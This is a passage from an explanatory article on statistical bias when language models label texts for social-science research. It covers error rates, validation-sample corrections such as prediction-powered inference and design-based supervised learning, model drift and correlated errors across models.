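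The main conclusion therefore held, but every model's scores made the programme look less effective. Noise could explain part of this. If the effects are measured in standard deviations, random noise in the scores shrinks them in proportion to the correlation between the model's scores and the human scores. The highest correlation was 0.73, which would reduce an effect of 0.44 to about 0.32. Noise does not explain all of the difference, because Gemma 3 27B gave the largest effect of any model despite a lower correlation of 0.65.

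The other study's result was less robust. It had found that Russian state television was more likely to credit officials with good economic news than to blame them for bad news, a difference of about 0.24 in probability. Labels from two of OpenAI's open-weight models reproduced the result, but labels from Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B reversed it. Gemma and the larger OpenAI model disagreed on 50% of the news fragments, the rate expected if each yes-or-no label were chosen by coin toss.

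Disagreement on that scale suggests that the models understood the question differently. Whether a news item "attributes" an event to officials is often a matter of interpretation, and the paid online workers who produced the original labels may also have found it hard to judge. The reanalysis shows that the finding depends on who does the labelling, but not that the human labels were correct.

### How often the conclusion changes

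Baumann and colleagues measured the problem on a much larger scale. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets. One task was to decide whether a sentence from a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts with at least five prompts per task. The researchers then made 2,361 comparisons of how often a label appeared in two groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on the reference labels, most of which came from people.

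The table shows the results for some of the models. A false positive is a difference that is significant with the model's labels but not with the reference labels, and a missed effect is the opposite. A reversed effect is significant with both sets of labels but in opposite directions. The overall rate gives equal weight to comparisons with and without a real difference.

| Labeller | False positives (%) | Missed effects (%) | Reversed effects (%) | Overall (%) |
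|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 31.7 | 4.3 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 32.4 | 5.0 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3 | 37.0 | 6.9 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8 | 59.1 | 15.7 | 50.3 |
| Random labels | 8.0 | 93.0 | 4.3 | 52.6 |

Random labels produced few false positives because they are unrelated to the groups. GPT-4o's false positive rate was more than three times as high, as one would expect if its errors often differed between the groups, like those in the 92% example. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt led to wrong conclusions half the time despite scoring 93% on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to a real effect being detected in the right direction, the estimated size was off by 40% on average.

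However, these rates overstate how often a study would be seriously wrong. If the reference labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, the two results are nearly identical, but Baumann and colleagues count the model's as a false positive. The false positive rate approached 70% for comparisons just short of significance. It stayed high further from the threshold, so borderline cases don't explain all the false positives. The choice of groups may also have raised the rates. About half of the comparisons split the texts by whether they contained a keyword, such as "Trump" or "economy". The keyword is part of the text the model labels, so the model's errors are more likely to depend on it than on, say, the author's age.

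The models are also old. The newest hosted model was GPT-4o, and each model could write at most 20 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. The rates are therefore not a reliable guide to the best models of late 2026.

#### Choosing the answer

Baumann and colleagues call the problem *LLM hacking*, after "p-hacking", the practice of reanalysing data until a result becomes significant. It can be deliberate, or it can happen by accident when a researcher picks a reasonable model and prompt that give a wrong answer. For 94.4% of the comparisons without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68.3% of the real differences, at least one produced a significant result in the opposite direction.

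The first of these figures reflects the number of attempts as much as the models. With 18 models and at least five prompts, each comparison was attempted at least 90 times. Random labels give a false positive 8% of the time, so 90 independent sets of them would almost always include at least one. This is also why it is dangerous to try prompts until one gives the desired result. Hiring 90 teams of human coders to do the same would be far too expensive, but running 90 prompts may take an afternoon. Readers would also find the practice hard to detect because, as *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) notes, most studies report the results of only one prompt.

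Neither changing the level of detail in a prompt nor adding worked examples did much to reliably prevent wrong conclusions. In a statistical model predicting wrong conclusions, these two factors together accounted for about 0.1% of the explained variation. But changing the wording in a particular study could still change its result.

### Where the labels held up

The best evidence for model labels comes from newer models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 political science studies. Thirteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labelled 100 texts per study. The three researchers labelled the same texts from the same written instructions, without discussing them.

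They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, their average agreement with each other was 0.61. Agreement between models and people on those tasks ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 for every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest. On the other seven tasks, people's agreement with each other was 0.28, and their agreement with those models ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. The models disagreed with one another mostly on texts that people disagreed on too.

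Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much apparent model error comes from ambiguity in the texts or the instructions. In one experiment that supports this, they rewrote a task's instructions to include clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and agreement between people rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several models reached 0.54 to 0.64, but two of the smaller models did worse with the longer instructions.

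This is good news for labelling, but it doesn't show that the labels are safe to use in a regression. A model can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still make its mistakes mostly in one group. If a model and a person agree on 85% of texts, the estimated difference between two groups of equal size could change by up to 30 percentage points depending on whose labels the researcher uses. People's disagreements could also be related to the covariate, which is a reason to check human labels as well as the model's. The human benchmark was also fairly low because the coders had no training on the tasks, and a trained team would probably have agreed more.

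Ambiguity can't be the only cause of these errors. When Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, they still found high rates of wrong conclusions, though with weaker models.

Ferrara describes a case where the downstream results were reliable. Bäcker-Peral and colleagues used language models to turn scanned tables of vehicle registrations by county into data. Their method reduced serious errors from around 40% to under 1%, and the results of their analysis matched those from human-transcribed data. Transcription is a favourable case because a printed number has one correct reading, and an error rate below 1% leaves little room for bias in most comparisons. Tasks such as judging the tone of a headline or the blame implied by a news report lack both advantages.

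Researchers may doubt that some concepts have a true label. They could then define such a concept as whatever label a particular model produces, which would make the plug-in estimate correct by definition. Ludwig and colleagues object that this changes the research question, because readers want to know about the tone of the news, not how GPT-4o labels it. The meaning of a published result would also be in doubt whenever a new model labelled the same texts differently.

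### When the hosted model changes

Another problem is that a company hosting a model can change it. Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024, cited in Ludwig et al.) sent the same prompt to GPT-4o over several months, and the results changed from month to month although OpenAI had announced no change to the model. Some variation between runs is normal, so a convincing test compares the change over a month with the change between repeats on the same day.

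This drift makes a study hard to replicate and can also bias the original result. If a researcher labels newspapers from the 1990s in March and those from the 2000s in June, any change in the model will look like a change between the decades. Labelling the texts in random order prevents this bias, but someone who tries to repeat the study two years later may find that the company has retired the model. An open-weight model avoids both problems because the researcher can keep a copy and report exactly which version she used.

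### Simulated respondents

Some researchers use a language model in place of people in surveys or experiments. The same framework applies: the text is a survey question or a set of experimental instructions, $V$ is people's average response to it, and $\hat V$ is the model's response. If the model's errors differ between versions of an experiment, the estimated effect will be biased.

Ludwig and colleagues review studies with mixed results. Some found that models reproduce the results of published experiments. But Santurkar and colleagues (2023) and Boelaert and colleagues (2024) found that models could not accurately reproduce people's answers to opinion polls, and Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) found that simulated participants in psychology experiments seemed to produce more false positives than people did. One possible reason is that simulated participants vary too little. If their answers have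 half the standard deviation of real answers, the same difference between two conditions will be twice as large relative to its standard error. A researcher can also create as many simulated participants as she likes, which shrinks the standard error further but does not reduce the bias.

Because of training leakage, a new experiment that nobody has yet run on people is a fairer test than a published one.

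Simulated answers may be more useful for deciding which studies to repeat with people. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) tests this on 14 behavioural studies. The method assumes only that the relative strength of the associations a model has learned may be informative, not that the model's answers are distributed like people's. The predictions of which findings would replicate had F1 scores between 55% and 77%, depending on the model. With only 14 studies, one or two different predictions would change those scores considerably.

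## Correcting model labels with a validation sample

A researcher who has used a model to label her texts can measure the bias in her regression with a validation sample, a random subset of the texts that she carefully labels by hand. She then calculates the model's error, $\Delta$, on each text in the sample.

Ludwig and colleagues recommend a correction that takes two regressions. The first uses the model's labels on the remaining texts and gives the plug-in estimate. The second regresses the errors in the validation sample on the covariate, and its coefficient, $\hat\lambda$, estimates the bias. The researcher then subtracts:

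$$\hat\beta_{\text{corrected}} = \hat\beta_{\text{plug-in}} - \hat\lambda$$

(One equation in their paper has a plus sign here, but their derivation and their instructions both require subtraction.)

### The 92% example, corrected

In the earlier example, a model with 92% accuracy produced a gap of eight percentage points between two groups of 5,000 texts, although 30% of each group was really positive. Suppose the researcher takes a separate 500 texts, 250 from each group, has the model label them, and labels them by hand as well. On average she will find these errors:

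| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Texts labelled by hand | 250 | 250 |
| Wrongly labelled positive by the model | 20 | 5 |
| Wrongly labelled negative by the model | 5 | 10 |
| Net error | +15 (6%) | −5 (−2%) |

The errors differ by 6 − (−2) = 8 points between the groups, so the corrected gap is 8 − 8 = 0.

That is the average result, and any one validation sample will miss it by some amount. In the first group, the error is +1 for 8% of texts, −1 for 2% and zero for the rest. Its mean is 0.06 and its variance is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964. The same calculation gives 0.0596 for the second group. The model's labels also have a sampling error of their own, with variances of 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.2304 and 0.28 × 0.72 = 0.2016. The standard error of the corrected gap is therefore

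$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2304+0.2016}{5000}+\frac{0.0964+0.0596}{250}} = \sqrt{0.000086+0.000624} \approx 0.027$$

or 2.7 percentage points. If the researcher ignored the model and used only her 500 hand labels, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.21+0.21}{250}} \approx 0.041$$

or 4.1 points. To get down to 2.7 by hand she would need 0.42 / 0.00071, or about 590 texts per group, which is roughly 1,200 in total. The model's labels have saved her from reading about 700 texts.

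The corrected gap has a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 0.9 for the uncorrected gap, but the smaller figure measured the uncertainty around the wrong number. Nearly all of the uncertainty in the corrected gap comes from the 500 hand labels. Having the model label a million more texts would only reduce the standard error to 2.5, while hand-labelling 2,000 texts instead of 500 would reduce it to 1.6.

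### Tests on congressional bills

Ludwig and colleagues tested the correction in the same simulations on congressional bills that had shown the problems with the plug-in estimates. In each random sample of 5,000 bills, they revealed the human labels for 250 and calculated the corrected estimate. They drew 1,000 samples for each combination of topic, covariate, model and prompt. The table shows the coverage for the median regression and the regression at the 5th percentile. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the coefficient from the human labels.

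| Model | Plug-in, median (%) | Plug-in, 5th percentile (%) | Corrected, median (%) | Corrected, 5th percentile (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82 | 38 | 93 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | 92 | 64 | 93 | 90 |
| GPT-5 mini | 91 | 59 | 93 | 90 |
| GPT-5 nano | 78 | 39 | 93 | 91 |

GPT-5 nano is much newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo but did no better without the correction. The correction made all four models do equally well and brought coverage close to 95% even in the bad cases. The small remaining shortfall depended on the number of hand labels, with median coverage of about 90% for 125 validated bills, 94% for 500 and 95% for 1,250.

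The topics in this test were all common, each covering 13% to 28% of the bills. The results therefore provide little evidence about rare topics, which are harder to validate.

The corrected estimates were also more accurate than estimates from the hand labels alone with 125 to 500 validated bills, but not with 1,250, a quarter of the sample. The correction adds the sampling error of the model's labels on the remaining texts, which grows as those texts become fewer. If the researcher in the example hand-labelled half of her 10,000 texts, the corrected gap would have a standard error of 1.5 points, compared with 1.3 from the hand labels alone. She would then do better to drop the model's labels, or at least give them less weight.

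The correction needs another step when the label is the explanatory variable, as when a researcher asks whether good news raises share prices. A regression coefficient is a covariance divided by a variance, and the model's errors distort both. Ludwig and colleagues estimate each distortion separately in the validation sample and remove both before dividing. In the same kind of simulation, median coverage was again about 93%.

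Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, studied large datasets labelled by accurate models, where the measurement error is about as important as the sampling error. The uncorrected confidence intervals then have the right width but are centred on the wrong value. Larger standard errors would not fix this, although economists who worry about machine-made variables often worry that the standard errors are too small. For yes-or-no labels, their correction needs only an estimate of the false-positive rate from a validation sample, and it still works when the machine-labelled texts vastly outnumber the hand-labelled ones. They applied it to job advertisements that a highly accurate classifier had labelled as offering remote work or not. Most of the uncorrected estimates of how remote work relates to wages fell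 outside the corrected intervals.

### Prediction-powered inference

Subtracting one regression coefficient from another is a special case of a more general method. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) showed how to combine a small set of trusted measurements with a large set of predictions to estimate means, quantiles, and the coefficients of linear and logistic regressions. Their confidence intervals are valid whatever model made the predictions, and they get narrower as the predictions improve. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) independently found that these intervals had the right coverage, while those from an earlier correction by Wang and colleagues (2020) had it only under very strong assumptions. Researchers therefore need a valid correction method as well as a validation sample.

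The original method can do worse than hand labels alone when the predictions are poor. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, $\lambda$ (unrelated to the $\hat\lambda$ above), that the data determine. For the gap between two groups, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \hat\theta_{\text{hand}} + \lambda\,\big(\hat\theta_{\text{model, all texts}} - \hat\theta_{\text{model, hand-labelled texts}}\big)$$

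where "all texts" means the large set without hand labels. At $\lambda = 0$ this ignores the model, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the subtraction described above. In the 92% example, the best weight is about 0.77, which lowers the standard error from 2.7 to 2.5 points. The improvement is small because the model was fairly accurate to begin with. With a useless model the weight would be close to zero, and the researcher would lose almost nothing by having tried it.

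Without such a weight, the correction helps only if the model's errors have a lower variance than the true labels. A yes-or-no label that is positive for 30% of texts has a variance of 0.21. If a model's false positives and false negatives are equally common, the variance of its errors equals its error rate, so a model that is wrong 21% of the time brings no gain. For a label that is positive for only 2% of texts, the variance is 0.0196, and a model with 98% accuracy brings no gain, though a model could reach that accuracy by never giving the label.

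### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a closely related method for social scientists who label documents. It does not require every document to have the same chance of selection for the validation sample, as long as the researcher knows each document's chance and none is zero. They replace each label with a *pseudo-outcome*:

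$$\tilde Y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - \hat g_i)$$

Here $Y_i$ is the expert's label for document $i$, and $\hat g_i$ is a prediction of that label based on the model's label and anything else known about the document. The indicator $R_i$ is 1 if an expert has read the document and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that the document was chosen for reading. The researcher then uses the pseudo-outcomes in her regression as if they were ordinary labels.

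Suppose the prediction for a certain kind of document is 0.8, but experts would call only 60% of such documents positive, and each has a 5% chance of selection. An unread document gets 0.8. A document that an expert reads and calls positive gets 0.8 + 20 × 0.2 = 4.8, and one that the expert calls negative gets 0.8 − 20 × 0.8 = −15.2. These values make no sense as labels for single documents. But their average is

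$$0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times (0.6 \times 4.8 - 0.4 \times 15.2) = 0.60$$

which is exactly the experts' rate, although the prediction was wrong. To stop the prediction from fitting the same labels that later correct it, Egami and colleagues split the documents into groups and predict each group's labels with a rule learned from the others.

They tested the method on 17 labelling tasks with Flan-UL2, an older open model. Each dataset had about 500 texts, 100 of them with expert labels, and they used these to estimate how common each category was. The table shows four of the tasks. The last two columns give the typical error of the estimate in percentage points.

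| Task | Model accuracy (%) | Plug-in coverage (%) | Corrected coverage (%) | Error, hand labels alone | Error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6 | 0.6 | 96.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70.3 | 67.2 | 94.0 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 56.6 | 0.0 | 94.8 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech | 35.9 | 17.4 | 94.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The correction restored coverage even where the model was wrong most of the time, but in those cases the model's labels added almost nothing. On misinformation, where the model was most accurate, its labels helped as much as about 35 more hand labels would have, on top of the 100. In a separate test on congressional bills, the error was 14% lower than with hand labels alone when GPT-3 labelled the bills without examples, and 31% lower when its prompt included five examples. A better model is therefore still useful after the correction, because it reduces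 the number of texts people have to read.

*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that these corrected regressions improve when researchers keep the model's probabilities instead of only its chosen category. If a model gives a text a 55% chance of being positive, and that probability is accurate, the label "positive" has an expected squared error of 0.45, while the probability has one of 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.25. The correction removes the bias in both cases, but smaller errors leave less noise in the estimates.

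### How the validation sample can fail

The guarantees depend on how the researcher chooses the texts to read. Suppose the researcher in the 92% example skips texts she finds ambiguous, and half of the model's errors are on those texts. She will estimate a bias of about four points instead of eight, and a false gap of about four points will remain after the correction. The correction can also be wrong if she validates only texts from one newspaper or one decade. Reusing an old validation sample after adding new texts or switching to a new version of the model carries the same risk, because the errors may have changed.

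Researchers can also introduce error by using the same hand labels to choose a prompt and to estimate the correction. Ludwig and colleagues suggest using the validation sample to find the model and prompt with the smallest estimated bias. But with 250 texts per group, each bias estimate has a standard error of about 2.5 points. A researcher who tries 40 prompts and keeps the one with the smallest estimate will tend to pick one whose bias looks small by chance, so the correction will tend to be too small. She can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one part of the hand-labelled texts and estimating the correction on the rest.

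Done properly, the correction also makes it harder to find a prompt that gives a desired result, because every combination of model and prompt then estimates the same coefficient, the one the hand labels would give. The estimates still vary by chance, so a researcher has some room to choose among them, but much less than when each prompt has its own bias.

Rare categories need a different sampling plan. If 2% of 10,000 texts are positive, a random sample of 500 will contain only about ten positives. Suppose the model labels 400 texts positive, 150 of them correctly, and misses the other 50 positives. The researcher could read 200 of the 400 and 300 of the remaining 9,600, which would give her about 77 positives. Because she knows each text's chance of selection, she can weight texts from the first group by 2 and texts from the second by 32. Her estimate of how many positives the model missed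 will still be rough, because she will find only one or two of them and each stands for 32 texts.

#### When people disagree

The correction moves the estimate to what the hand labels would have given, including any bias in them. If there is no true gap but the reader overcounts positives by three points in the first group, the corrected gap will centre on three points. Hiding each text's group and the model's label from the readers can reduce this bias. Having two people label some of the same texts shows how much they disagree. Random mistakes are less harmful than a bias towards one group, but on a yes-or-no label they still make a real gap look smaller.

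Some concepts, such as how hopeful a speech sounds, may have no correct label for the readers to find. Ludwig and colleagues ask researchers to decide first whether there is any measurement procedure, even in principle, that they would trust. If there is, not wanting to pay for it is no excuse for leaving it out. If there isn't, Ludwig and colleagues advise comparing the model's labels with experts' labels to find out where and why they differ, which may help to define the concept.

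In many cases the researcher can also restate the question so that it has an answer. She could define the hopefulness of a speech as the average rating it would get from a certain group, such as trained coders with written instructions or adult voters. A single person's rating is then a noisy measure of that average, and the correction works if she assigns people from the group to speeches at random. If Democratic and Republican voters would rate the speeches differently, she can correct the estimate once for each party and report both. Readers will then know what she measured, though this doesn't settle what hopefulness is.

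### Whether more models can replace people

Taking a majority vote of three models' labels is faster than labelling by hand, but it doesn't correct errors that all three share. If each model is wrong on 10% of texts and their errors are independent, the vote is wrong on only 2.8%. If all three instead mislabel the same 6% of texts, the vote is wrong on at least 6%, and researchers can't detect those errors from the labels alone.

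Models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, tested on questions with more options, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, as did accurate models from different companies. Using the best model from each of three developers therefore gives less protection against shared errors than it seems to.

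Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, since two models that both gave the right answer would both be marked wrong. On a yes-or-no label, two wrong models always agree, so the important question is whether they are wrong about the same texts. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that, of more than 12,000 difficult questions, all 37 models it tested got the same 160 wrong. Even if every model had been wrong 70% of the time, independent errors would have produced a question that all of them missed in only about one of every 50 tests of that size. Differences in difficulty may partly explain these shared errors, but researchers most need an independent check on hard texts.

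A third dataset from Kim and colleagues is closer to labelling. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers rated some of the pairs by hand. For two typical models from different companies, the gaps between their ratings and the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates how correlated the models' errors are, because any quirk in a human rating shifts both gaps equally.

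*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends averaging labels over several prompts and models to make the remaining error smaller and closer to random. But averaging can't remove errors the models share, so the remaining error may be less random than before. The paper also recommends that experts label 5–10% of the texts. Having experts label a sample is sensible, but a percentage is a poor way to set its size, because the precision of the correction depends mainly on the number of texts labeled. Five percent is 50 texts in a collection of 1,000 and 50,000 in a collection of a million.

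#### Methods that need no hand labels

The most direct alternative, *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026), combines several imperfect labels for each text and corrects the regression without any trusted labels. This line of work goes back to 1979, when Dawid and Skene estimated observers' error rates from how often they agreed. In the simplest case, three models label texts yes or no, and each pair agrees on 82% of them. If the models are equally accurate and their errors are independent, each is right 90% of the time, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

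The calculation depends heavily on the models' errors being independent. If all three models are wrong about the same 10% of texts and make independent errors on the rest, the same 82% agreement means each model is right only 80% of the time. The 2026 method is more sophisticated, but it too relies on stronger assumptions about the models' errors than methods that use hand labels. Its paper presents the two approaches as complementary. The 2026 method is most useful where nobody can produce trusted labels.

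Battaglia and colleagues instead estimate the regression together with a statistical model of how the errors arise. This works well when the source of error is understood. For example, an index of economic uncertainty might use the share of newspaper articles each month that contain certain words. With few articles the share is noisy, and we can calculate how noisy from probability theory, but we have no comparable theory of when a language model will misread a headline.

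#### Labels as good as a person's

Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) argue in *GPT as a Measurement Tool* that model labels are already good enough for ordinary use. They compared OpenAI's models with human labels on more than 1,000 yes-or-no tasks from over 300 datasets, and the best models had a median accuracy of 85%. They also compared GPT-5 with individual human raters on 23 other measures, such as the politeness of a message or the state of democracy in a country. GPT-5 was closer to the human consensus than a typical rater on 13, further from it on three, and about level on seven. Results hardly changed between prompts with the same meaning. OpenAI supported the work and employed two of the three researchers.

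This is a good argument against treating one person's labels as the truth. If a study would otherwise rely on a single hurried coder, GPT-5 may well be the better choice. But accuracy on the worst tenth of the yes-or-no tasks was around 50% or lower, no better than chance, and a researcher with a new task doesn't know in advance whether it is one of them. As with the labels that Nakamura and colleagues tested, closeness to the human consensus also doesn't show whether the errors are related to a covariate.

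Checking a sample by hand costs much less than rating everything by hand. Asirvatham and colleagues estimate that rating 100,000 church sermons on ten attributes would cost about $1,100 with GPT-5 and $700,000 with people paid $15 an hour. At that rate, people could rate a random sample of 500 sermons for about $3,500.
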